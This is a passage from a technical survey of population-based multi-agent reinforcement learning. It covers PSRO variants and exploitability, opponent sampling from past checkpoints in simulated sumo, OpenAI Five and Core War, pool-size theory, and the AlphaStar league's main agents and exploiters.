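Changing the equilibrium rule, or the whole meta-solver, doesn't remove the problem. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that for any meta-solver that uses only the results between stored policies, and for any N, they can construct a game with N policies where PSRO either never finds an equilibrium or finds one only after adding all N. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses a single policy, and a meta-solver designed for that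 game would find it within three iterations. But designing one requires payoffs from the whole game, which nobody has in advance.

### Why exploitability can rise

PSRO rarely runs to completion in a large game, so the quality of the mixture when training stops matters. That mixture can be worse than the starting policy. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) show this in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* with a game of three policies. The payoffs below are to the row player and match their reported results.

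| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If both pools hold only A, the best response is B, which wins 1, so the exploitability is 1. Once B is added to the pools, the equilibrium puts all its weight on B because B beats A. But C beats B by 2, so the exploitability rises to 2. (McAleer and colleagues give 2 and 4 because they add the two players' losses.) The next iteration adds C and solves the game, but a developer who stopped after one iteration would have been better off with A. In other games of this type, the increase can be arbitrarily large.

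The pool has not got worse, since a player could still put all the weight on A. Yao and colleagues therefore measure progress by population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the stored policies can reach. It never rises as the pool grows. In the example, adding B lowers it from 1 to 2/3, because a player who uses A two thirds of the time and B one third loses at most 2/3 on average. Double oracle does not find this mixture because it considers only opponents in the pool, which does not yet include C.

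### Training several policies at once

PSRO is hard to run in parallel because each policy trains against a mixture that depends on the previous policy. Pipeline PSRO, which McAleer and others introduced in 2020, trains several policies at once and arranges them in levels. The lowest policy trains against a mixture of finished policies, and each policy above it trains against a mixture that also includes the unfinished policies below it. When the lowest policy stops improving, it joins the finished policies, and the others move down a level with much of their training already done.

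The method achieved the best results at the time in Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. But its final mixture is not necessarily stronger than plain PSRO's. In Goofspiel, a card game where players bid for prizes by revealing cards at the same time, Yao and colleagues found that Pipeline PSRO won 53% of its games against plain PSRO, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference could be chance.

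Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, combined parallel training with a way to avoid filling in the table. While the new policy trains, their method shifts the opponent's mixture towards whichever stored policies do best against it, so the training games provide all the information the method needs. They report that it ran 50 times faster and used a tenth of the data in Leduc Hold'em and Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, with exploitability similar to earlier PSRO methods. Those figures cover both changes together, so they don't show how much parallel training contributed.

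### Finding the hardest mixture to beat

McAleer and colleagues designed anytime double oracle to keep exploitability from rising. It uses the mixture of stored policies with the best worst-case result against all opponents in the full game, including those outside the pool. In the three-policy game, that mixture is two thirds A and one third B. In rock-paper-scissors with only rock and paper in the pool, it is one third rock and two thirds paper, with an exploitability of 1/3, whereas double oracle would play only paper. They prove that exploitability never rises from one iteration to the next and that the method still ends at a Nash equilibrium.

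Calculating that mixture exactly is impractical in a large game. Anytime PSRO approximates it by training an opponent against the mixture and adjusting the mixture's weights as the opponent improves. The opponent is an approximate best response by the end of an iteration, so it can go straight into the other player's pool. The method needs no more games than ordinary PSRO. If the best responses are exact and the mixture's remaining exploitability is at most ε at each stage, exploitability can rise by at most 2ε per iteration.

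In McAleer and colleagues' tests, the exploitability of Anytime PSRO mostly stayed level or fell, though in a tiny version of Battleship it varied more than under plain PSRO. They suspect that the iterations were too short for the weights to settle. Zhang and colleagues later compared the methods on 13-card Goofspiel. After a quarter of the training budget, Anytime PSRO had a population exploitability of 0.22, against 0.41 for PSRO with the equilibrium meta-solver. By the end, both were at 0.19. The early lead fits Anytime PSRO's purpose, which is to have a usable mixture whenever training stops.

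### Adding policies that randomise

Anytime PSRO still adds one best response at a time. These policies are usually deterministic, and an equilibrium may need a very large number of them. In ten rounds of matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, one player wins if the coins match, and both see the result before the next round. At equilibrium both players must be unpredictable in every round, so all 1,024 sequences of heads and tails must be possible. Against any fixed sequence from the opponent, a deterministic policy produces only one of them, so the pool needs at least 1,024 such policies. A single policy that tosses a fair coin each round would replace them all.

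One solution, from *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, is to restrict the players to selected sequences of actions instead of whole policies, and to add new sequences as the algorithm runs. Players can then mix at each decision, not only when they draw a policy at the start of a game.

McAleer and colleagues' Self-Play PSRO keeps whole policies but adds a randomised one at each iteration. The method trains an extra policy against the opponent's current best response, while that best response trains against the player's mixture, which includes the extra policy. As both change, the extra policy may pass through many different strategies. Its average over the iteration joins the pool, along with the usual best response. The extra policy learns from games the method would have played anyway, so it needs more computation but no additional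 games.

McAleer and colleagues tested this on a version of rock-paper-scissors with 50 moves, where the equilibrium uses all of them equally. Self-Play PSRO did far better than a method that adds only single moves, which has to find all 50. When the learners used tables instead of neural networks, it also had lower exploitability from the first iteration in Leduc Hold'em, small Battleship and four-round rock-paper-scissors. With neural networks, it kept an early advantage in Liar's Dice, Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors. After five iterations on repeated rock-paper-scissors, the averaged policies had much more weight in the final mixture than the ordinary best responses.

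Self-Play PSRO's advantage over Anytime PSRO is mainly early in training. The weights are harder to set while one of the policies is still changing, so Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching to Anytime PSRO partway through, but have no rule for when.

### Rewarding policies for being different

Several other variants reward a new policy for being unlike the ones in the pool. The hope is that a varied pool leaves fewer gaps for an opponent to exploit. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed an early version in 2019. They measure the diversity of a pool by

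diversity = Σ p(i) × q(j) × max(0, u(i, j))

where p(i) and q(j) are the equilibrium weights of policies i and j, u(i, j) is the payoff of i against j, and the sum covers every pair. Only wins count, and only between policies that have weight in the equilibrium. A pool of rock, paper and scissors scores 1/3, because three of the nine equally likely pairings are wins worth 1 point. A pool with only rock scores zero.

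Their training method, rectified PSRO, gives each policy in the equilibrium its own successor. The successor trains against the opponents that its parent beats or draws with, so it builds on the parent's strengths and ignores its weaknesses. But the method can stop before it reaches an equilibrium. In Yao and colleagues' Goofspiel test, plain PSRO beat rectified PSRO in 61% of games.

Yao and colleagues also object to the shared goal of this and several later diversity measures, which is to enlarge what Balduzzi and colleagues named the gamescape. Each stored policy has a row of results against the opponent's stored policies, and the gamescape is the range of results that the player can produce by mixing these rows. Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability.

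Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Suppose the opponent's pool holds only rock. Paper beats rock and scissors loses to it, so a player with both can get any average result from −1 to 1 by mixing them. Adding rock to the player's pool doesn't extend that range, because rock against rock gives 0, but it reduces the player's lowest possible exploitability from 1/3 to 0.

Suppose the game has a fourth move, resigning, which always loses 2 points. A pool of paper and resigning covers every result from −2 to 1, a wider range than rock, paper and scissors can produce. It is still a much worse pool, because paper is its only useful move and scissors beats paper. Training for a wider range can therefore reward a policy for losing.

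Yao and colleagues' alternative, Policy Space Diversity, compares what policies do instead of how they score. Each new policy maximises

score against the opponent's mixture + λ × distance to the nearest mixture of the player's own pool

where λ sets how much the distance matters. The distance is the average difference between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the mixture, over the situations that the new policy meets. Rock now earns a reward in the first example, because no mixture of paper and scissors ever plays rock. In practice, Yao and colleagues sample some mixtures and use the smallest distance they find.

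They prove that adding a policy that maximises this objective always makes new mixtures possible and lowers population exploitability, until the pool contains an equilibrium. Plain PSRO also makes new mixtures possible each time it adds an exact best response, so the diversity term can only speed up a process that already works in theory. How much it helps depends on λ, and they give no general rule for choosing λ.

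In 8-card Goofspiel, their method won 58% of games against plain PSRO, 63% against Pipeline PSRO and 64% against rectified PSRO. Zhang and colleagues' results on 13-card Goofspiel are more mixed. They paired Policy Space Diversity with four meta-solvers, and early in training the diversity term increased population exploitability with all four. By the end, exploitability was lower with the diversity term for three of the meta-solvers, but higher for the equilibrium meta-solver, at 0.21 compared with 0.19 without the term.

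### Testing a policy before adding it

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Global PSRO, trains several candidate policies and estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each one to the pool. It does this because a best response that beats the current mixture may still leave the pool as exploitable as before.

The candidates train against different mixtures of the stored policies. One mixture comes from an ordinary meta-solver, and the rest are random. Training a separate network for each candidate would take a lot of compute, so a single network takes the mixture as an input and learns to respond to all of them. A second shared network acts as the opponent and searches for a best response to each enlarged pool. The candidate that gives the pool the lowest estimated exploitability is added, together with the opponent's best response to that enlarged pool.

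The table shows population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel after 154 million steps of play, averaged over four runs. The games that Global PSRO uses to test candidates count towards its budget. NeuPL is another method that stores the whole pool in one network.

| Method | Population exploitability |
| --- | --- |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.37 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.23 |
| Policy Space Diversity, equilibrium | 0.21 |
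| PSRO, equilibrium | 0.19 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.19 |
| Policy Space Diversity, equal weights | 0.15 |
| NeuPL, equilibrium | 0.14 |
| Global PSRO | 0.05 |

NeuPL's higher figure suggests that sharing a network explains only part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time in smaller games. Performance dropped most when they picked a candidate at random or trained only the candidate from the ordinary meta-solver, so the improvement depends on having several candidates and testing them.

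These figures are estimates, because 13-card Goofspiel is too large for an exact calculation. They come from opponents trained to exploit each pool, and a better opponent might find weaknesses that these missed. The advantage disappears in very small games such as Kuhn poker, where PSRO with the equilibrium meta-solver did slightly better than Global PSRO, probably because a few stored policies already cover most of the game. Zhang and colleagues studied only two-player zero-sum games and expect population exploitability to be harder to compute when there are more players or when the players' interests partly coincide.

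## Replaying old checkpoints in wrestling, Dota 2 and Core War

Checkpoint replay takes much less computation than policy-space response oracles because it trains a single network throughout and has no meta-game to fill in or solve. The developer periodically adds a copy of the network to a pool, and the network plays some or all of its training games against copies drawn from that pool. The developer must decide how far back to draw opponents from and how often, and the best choices have differed between games in experiments.

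### Simulated sumo wrestlers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to compete in a 3D world with realistic physics. The bodies were a humanoid with 17 powered joints and a four-legged "ant" with eight. The contests included a race to opposite sides of an arena, a penalty shoot-out, and a form of sumo in which a player wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring.

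In the race, they first trained each ant against the latest version of its opponent. One ant got better early on, and the other never caught up. Training against randomly chosen old versions was more stable, probably because an ant that has fallen behind can still beat some of its opponent's old versions, so its wins and losses still carry information about which moves help. Replay therefore helped here with a problem other than cycling or forgetting.

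Bansal and colleagues then used sumo to test how far back the opponents should go. At iteration v, they drew each opponent uniformly from the versions saved between iterations δv and v, where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.5, a wrestler at iteration 1,000 meets opponents from iterations 500 to 1,000. Setting δ to 1 gives plain self-play, and 0 gives the whole history. The window gets longer as training goes on, but unless δ is 0, every version eventually drops out.

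The survey by Zhang and colleagues classes δ = 0 as fictitious play. The opponents fit that description, because the learner faces an even mixture of all its past versions. But the convergence theorems assume that the learner plays something close to a best response to that mixture, and here it takes only a small step towards beating it before the mixture changes.

Bansal and colleagues trained wrestlers with four values of δ and played them against each other. The table shows each wrestler's average result against the other three. Many games ended in a draw, so wins and losses don't add up to 100%.

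| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The humanoid did best with the newest half of its history. With the whole history it was only a little better than with none, and it lost 73% of its games against the wrestler trained on the newest half. The ant clearly did best with the whole history and did about equally well in the other three settings.

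Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the earliest opponents. An untrained ant moving at random in a small ring is still hard to push out, so it remains a useful opponent. An untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps, so the learner gains almost nothing from playing against it.

These averages come from 800 games for each pairing, at 30 different points in training. But they compare only four wrestlers for each body, one per setting, and Bansal and colleagues say elsewhere that different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour, so some of the gaps could be luck. The test also measured strength against three particular opponents, not how often the wrestlers cycled or how much a best response could win against them.

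### Why early policies get more than their share

A uniform draw from a growing pool favours the oldest policies, and the effect is large. Suppose a learner adds one policy to the pool at each step and then draws one opponent. The first policy is certain to be the opponent at step 1, has a half chance at step 2, a third at step 3, and so on. After 100 steps the learner has drawn it

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2 times

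on average. The fiftieth policy enters at step 50, so its total is only 1/50 + 1/51 + … + 1/100, or about 0.7. The first ten policies account for almost a third of all the draws. Hernandez (2022), in *Opponent Awareness at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack*, includes a proof of the bias.

Hernandez and colleagues worried that this would tie the learner to opponents that play almost at random. They cite evidence from board games that stronger training opponents can produce stronger learners. Their correction gives each policy a probability proportional to

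1 / (n × (n − e)²)

where n is the size of the pool and e is the policy's place in the order of entry, counting from zero. The factor n is the same for every policy, so it cancels out. The newest policy therefore has a weight of 1, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/9, and so on.

The table compares the average number of draws per policy after 100 steps under this rule and two of Bansal and colleagues' windows.

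| Policy | Whole history | Newest half | Hernandez and colleagues' correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10th | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 50th | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 90th | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The correction evens out each policy's total draws, but nearly all of those draws come while the policy is new. The fiftieth policy gets about 95% of its draws within ten steps of joining the pool. At step 100, the newest policy has a 61% chance of being the opponent, and the first has less than a 0.01% chance. Training is close to plain self-play again, which explains why Hernandez and colleagues saw the cycling return. They conclude that their rule over-corrects.

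Sampling opponents only from the newest half of past policies also removes most of the bias, and it spreads the games against each policy over a longer period. But once a policy is too old to be sampled, the learner can forget how to beat it, as happened in Hernandez and colleagues' experiments with repeated rock-paper-scissors.

Hernandez and colleagues were surprised to find the same pattern in Connect Four, where skill matters much more than the choice of style. Of the run's 60 checkpoints, numbers 12 to 19 together had 27% of the weight in the meta-game's equilibrium, so policies from early in the run could still beat much later ones. They suggest that Connect Four may have cycles of its own, or that the neural network may introduce them. Training on the whole history avoided the problem in both games.

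Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a learner could still beat its own past checkpoints, while Bansal and colleagues measured how well it did in a tournament against learners trained in other ways. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, since Bansal and colleagues' humanoid wrestlers did better with half of their history than with all of it. A humanoid that spends much of its training on opponents that fall over may keep every old win and still improve more slowly.

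### OpenAI Five: one game in five against the past

OpenAI tried a compromise on a much larger scale with OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base in games that last about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program trained over ten months and then beat the reigning world champions, team OG, two games to none.

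The latest version played against itself in 80% of its training games and against an older version in the other 20%. Berner and colleagues say the older versions were used to make its strategies more robust and to prevent "strategy collapse", which is their term for forgetting that happens because a policy needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

They did not draw the older versions uniformly. Every ten iterations, the current version joined the pool with a quality score equal to the highest score already there. The probability of drawing opponent i was proportional to e^q(i), where q(i) is its score. If the old version won the game, its score stayed the same. If the current version won, the old one's score changed to

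q(i) − 0.01 / (N × p(i))

where N is the number of old versions and p(i) is the probability of drawing opponent i.

With 100 old versions and equal scores, for example, each has a 1% chance of being drawn. N × p(i) is then 1, so a defeat lowers a version's score by 0.01 and makes it about 1% less likely to be drawn. A version with half that chance loses twice as many points per defeat, which offsets its playing half as often. Each version's score therefore falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current version beats it. If the pool and the win rates stayed fixed for 100,000 games against old versions, an opponent that lost 90% of its games would become about 55 times less likely to be drawn than one that lost half.

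Like AlphaStar's weighting by win rate, this rule concentrates practice on opponents that are still difficult. It can also respond to forgetting, although slowly. If the current version starts losing to an old opponent again, that opponent's score stops falling while the other scores keep falling, so its share of the games gradually recovers.

The distribution also shows how fast the program is improving. Early in training, the probability of drawing a past version fell steeply with its age, because new versions easily beat even recent ones. Later, when progress had slowed, the program drew opponents from many more of its past versions, an adjustment that a fixed window can't make.

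Besides requiring storage, replaying old opponents reduces the usable training data from each game. OpenAI Five learned with PPO, which needs data from the current policy or one very close to it. Both sides produce such data when the current version plays itself, but only one side does when it plays an old version. Moving 20% of games to old opponents would therefore reduce the usable data per game by a tenth, and moving all of them would halve it. Training on the old versions' moves as well would not make up the loss, because Berner and colleagues found that training slowed, sometimes severely, when the data came from parameters more than a few versions out of date.

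The victory over OG doesn't show how much the old opponents contributed. Training also varied the characters, their equipment and their starting conditions, partly to expose the program to a wide range of situations. Berner and colleagues say the experiments were too large and expensive to investigate every detail, and that they settled many details without full ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part of a system at a time.

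A public trial gives some idea of how robust the result was. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, and 29 teams beat it 42 times in all. Its win rate was 99.4%, but that includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Without those games, OpenAI Five lost about 1%. The players had only a few days to find weaknesses, so the trial is a much weaker test than training a best response. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* notes that human players did find ways to exploit the program.

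### Evolving programs for Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cycles replay removes, which the wrestling and OpenAI Five work does not. It uses Core War, a 1984 game in which short computer programs called warriors share memory and try to make each other crash. The last one running wins. A warrior may scatter harmful instructions through the memory, copy itself to many places, or scan for opponents before it attacks. Other researchers had already seen rock-paper-scissors patterns among such strategies.

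Kumar and colleagues start from one warrior and add a new champion in each round. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and changes existing ones. A search algorithm tests the results and keeps the best warrior of each type, defined by how many parallel processes it starts and how much of the memory it uses. The round's champion is the warrior that does best against the last K champions, or against only the previous one when K = 1.

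All the warriors run in the memory at the same time, and those still alive share the points at each moment. In a battle between two, if one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5. With more opponents, a new warrior can score well even if it can't beat each of them individually, because the old champions also make each other crash.

The language model's weights never change, so nothing it has learned is lost between rounds. Each search can also use all the earlier champions as starting material, whatever the value of K. Any cycles must therefore come from the game, the choice of opponents and some chance in the search.

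Kumar and colleagues ran the process from 96 human-written warriors, with values of K from 1 to 10. They counted a cycle whenever champion a beat champion b, b beat c and c beat a. The total number of cycles across all runs was 77% lower with K = 10 than with K = 1.

As a separate measure of strength, the champions played 317 human-written warriors that had not been opponents in the search. A champion's generality is the share of these warriors that it beats or draws with. Average generality rose from round to round at every value of K, including K = 1. Even the lineages with the most cycles were therefore getting better against unfamiliar opponents, so the 77% drop does not measure how much stronger a longer history makes the warriors.

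Training against a changing series of opponents did matter. In an earlier experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, with no further rounds. For 96% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But an average evolved warrior could do this against only 28%, because it had specialised in beating its one opponent. Training with K = 1 also uses one opponent at a time, but the opponent changes every round, which was enough to make the champions more general.

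Some of the drop in cycles may reflect slower change between champions rather than better strategies. In the version that keeps every champion, the newest one is half of the opposition when there are two and a tenth of it when there are ten. The objective therefore changes less with each round, much as each new move counts for less in fictitious play. Kumar and colleagues found that the champions' behaviour also changed more slowly in later rounds, which they attribute partly to the smaller changes in the objective. Champions that behave alike are more likely to draw with each other, and a draw can't be part of a cycle. The trend in their data also implies that behaviour would take an exponentially large number of rounds to settle completely.

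Counting only triples can miss longer cycles when draws are possible. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, but a draws with c and b draws with d. These four warriors form a cycle that contains no cycle of three. Counting triples is still common because finding long cycles in a large table of results is computationally hard.

### How large the pool has to be

How many past opponents a learner needs to train against depends on how many different styles of play it has to cope with at once. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* argues that the number of styles changes with skill. It describes a game as a spinning top, with the worst strategies at the bottom and the best at the top. The width at each height is the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. Few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything, and few are close to perfect, but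 there can be a huge variety in between.

The paper proves that the middle can be very wide. If players can make many moves before the result is settled, they can use those moves to signal which strategy they are following. A designer can then make each strategy win or lose depending on its opponent, producing any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. In noughts and crosses this works for 47 strategies. In Go there is a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use these artificial strategies, but they show that a learner can't collect every style.

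To find out how many opponents the learner needs, the paper considers a simplified game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. The learner keeps a fixed-size pool of strategies, and at each step it replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats every strategy in the pool. The new strategy can't come from a layer below that of the pool's best strategy, because it would lose to that strategy. It can come from the same layer unless the pool already contains that whole layer, in which case it must come from a higher one.

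Rock-paper-scissors with several levels of skill is an example. Each move has a weak, a medium and a strong version, and any stronger version beats any weaker one. A pool with room for one policy can cycle from weak rock to weak paper to weak scissors forever. If the pool holds all three weak moves, no weak move beats all of them, so a new policy that beats the whole pool has to be medium or strong. A pool as large as the layer guarantees progress, but a smaller one may also work, and in this example two weak moves would be enough.

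If the pool starts below the widest layer, it has to be as large as that layer. The layers above it are smaller, so a learner that starts from a good imitation of human play, or that uses search, may need fewer opponents. There is no simple way to find out how wide a game is without exploring the whole tree of possible moves, so a developer can't use this result to choose a pool size.

The paper tests the idea on tables of results. For board games such as Connect Four and small versions of Go, the researchers collected about 1,000 game-playing programs per game, with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They started with a pool of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest program that beat the pool on average, to make progress as hard as possible.

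Small pools cycled. Larger pools reached higher levels before they got stuck, and above a critical size the process reached the best programs in almost every game. Two artificial games behaved differently, as the theory predicts. Pools of every size kept cycling in the purely cyclic game, and a pool of one was enough in the purely transitive game.

This experiment drew newcomers from a fixed list instead of training networks, so it leaves out both forgetting and failed training runs. The evidence for StarCraft is weaker still, because the table came from 900 policies in AlphaStar's own league, most of which had trained to beat earlier ones. The paper acknowledges that the shape it finds may reflect that training process rather than StarCraft itself.

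*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) repeated the test with real chess data. Since real games don't divide neatly into layers, it used Nash clusters, an approximation from the earlier paper. The first cluster contains the strategies that have weight in a Nash equilibrium, the second contains those that have weight once the first cluster is removed, and so on. The smallest pool that let training converge did not always match the size of the largest cluster, partly because clusters are looser than layers, so a pool that covers a whole cluster may still be too small.

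Pool size in the theory also refers to the number of different strategies, not the number of saved checkpoints. A thousand checkpoints from one run may all play much the same way, and adding more of them would not make the pool more diverse. Bansal and colleagues noticed that after very long training, their wrestlers did well against the kind of opponent they had trained with but poorly against opponents from runs with other random seeds. They tried training three wrestlers together, each against current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from this group clearly beat the best of three humanoids trained separately. Training together made little difference for the ants, perhaps because ants from separate runs already behaved much alike.

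## The AlphaStar league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, in a group of policies it called a league. The league was larger than Bansal and colleagues' group of three wrestlers, which were all trained to beat whatever opponent they drew, and its members had different training goals. Some policies were trained to beat everyone, and others only to find weaknesses to exploit.

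In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and send armies against each other, and each sees only the enemy units within sight of their own. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Zerg or Protoss), which have different units and buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10^26 possibilities. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) say that the game has a vast number of strategies that beat one another in cycles.

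### Three jobs

The league trained 12 policies at once and regularly added frozen copies of them to a shared opponent pool. The three main agents, one per race, were the policies DeepMind wanted to end up with. The other nine were exploiters, whose purpose was to make the main agents harder to beat.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
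| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% the whole pool, 15% opponents that cause trouble | Main agents, current or past | The whole pool |
| When a copy joins the pool | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating the whole pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with probability 25% |

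A main agent plays the remaining 15% of its games against past main agents that it can no longer beat and against past main exploiters, to address forgetting directly. If none of these opponents gives it trouble, it plays those games against itself instead.

A reset returns an exploiter to its starting policy, which imitates human players. An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. For example, a main exploiter might find an early surprise attack that most opponents would stop but the current main agents don't. Its frozen copy stays in the pool, so the main agents have to learn a defence, while the exploiter is reset and may find a different strategy. League exploiters look for strategies that nothing in the pool can beat. Main exploiters don't target league exploiters, so those strategies may still have weaknesses.

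A newly reset main exploiter may lose almost every game to a strong main agent, and it learns little from constant losses. While it wins less than 20% of the time, half of its games are against past versions of the main agents, which are easier to beat.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

To avoid wasting games on easy opponents, Vinyals and colleagues made the draw depend on results, in a method they call prioritised fictitious self-play. A learning policy A meets the stored policy B with probability

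f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C))

where x(B) is the probability that A beats B, the sum covers every candidate opponent C, and f turns a win rate into a weight. They use two versions of f:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The hard weight is the default, and a larger p raises the share of games played against the most difficult opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the variance weight instead.

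If a learner beats the three policies in a pool 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the hard weights with p = 2 are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. These add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of the games. The variance weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50.

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Uniform draw | Squared weight, (1 − x)² | Variance weight, x(1 − x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
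| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |
| **Share of all training games won** | 53% | 29% | 48% |

The squared weight is close to zero for the easy opponent. The variance weight is highest for the evenly matched one, because x(1 − x) is the variance of a result scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which peaks when the result is hardest to predict. The two weights differ most for very strong opponents. If the learner wins only 2% of its games against a policy, the squared weight is 0.96, close to its maximum, even though nearly all those games end the same way. The variance weight is 0.02, so the learner rarely meets that opponent until the learner has improved.

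The hard weight suits main agents because an exploiter that finds a weakness may be only one policy in a large pool. Imagine 900 stored policies, of which the main agent beats 899 in 95% of games and loses to the last one 95% of the time. A uniform draw picks the last one once in 900 games, so ignoring it barely lowers the main agent's average win rate. The hard weight, which here is the square of the main agent's loss rate, picks it in 29% of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the hard weight as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average one. Robinson's convergence theorem is about best responses to the plain average of past play, so it doesn't cover this kind of draw.

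An opponent that the learner always beats has a hard weight of zero, so it drops out of training. The learner could then forget how to beat it, and no training game would show this. AlphaStar's training system therefore ran extra evaluation games to keep the table of win rates up to date.

### Strong on average, weak against its own past

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in shorter runs of 10 billion steps, on one map and with only Protoss players. Each run would take a little over two days at the main run's speed of about 50,000 steps a second. The table compares four ways of choosing opponents for a main agent, without any exploiters. Strength is an Elo rating, as used in chess, and a bot that never acts has a rating of zero. The last column is the main agent's lowest win rate against any past version of itself, averaged over training.

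| Training opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past versions, uniform draw | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised draw | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a much stronger policy than training only against past opponents, whichever way they were chosen. Its lead of 246 rating points over the policy trained with prioritised selection corresponds to winning about 65% of games, by the formula that Vinyals and colleagues give. But at a typical point in training, the self-play policy lost more often than it won against at least one of its own past versions. The policies trained only against past opponents were weaker but forgot far less.

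Mixing the two kinds of training gave both the highest rating and the best worst-case result. Compared with plain self-play, the mixture gained only 21 rating points, equivalent to winning about 51% of games, but its lowest win rate rose from 46% to 71%. A developer who looked only at ratings would have seen almost no reason to keep old opponents.

Prioritised sampling of past opponents added 130 points over uniform sampling but hardly changed the policy's worst result against its past versions. In this test, prioritising sped up improvement, and either method prevented most of the forgetting. A newly trained opponent could still do better against the policy than any of those past versions.

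### What the exploiters added

Another set of short runs added the exploiters one type at a time and measured both the main agent's rating and the performance of the whole league. League performance is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using the equilibrium mixture of its stored policies.

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
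| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters therefore improved both the main agent and the pool, but they improved the pool much more. The league of main agents produced a fairly strong main agent, but as a pool it did very poorly against a more varied league. Part of the last gain in rating may come from the choice of test opponents, which included 20 league exploiters from the full run. Only the third league had trained its main agent against policies of that kind.

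In the full run, exploiters also accounted for nearly all the cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted sets of three policies where each beats the next at least 70% of the time and the last beats the first. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents. Exploiters made up three quarters of the policies in training, so they appear in more of the possible trios, but far fewer than 15,000 times as many. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and recent policies had most of the weight in the equilibrium of the whole pool. One main agent had weight in the equilibrium from day 20 but had none five days later.

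Main agents also beat a growing share of 17 test policies from outside the league, each following a particular human strategy. Vinyals and colleagues take both this and the main exploiters' declining performance as signs of growing robustness. The decline is weaker evidence, because each main exploiter restarts from the same human-like policy and has a limited number of steps to beat a target that keeps improving. It could fail because it runs out of steps, even if the target still has weaknesses.

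In a public test on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking system, AlphaStar reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. It played under anonymous accounts, which kept opponents from studying it. Vinyals and colleagues say that, under these conditions, the test did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people played it repeatedly.

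### Human games kept the strategies varied

Keeping old opponents preserves strategies that training has found, but it doesn't discover new ones. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

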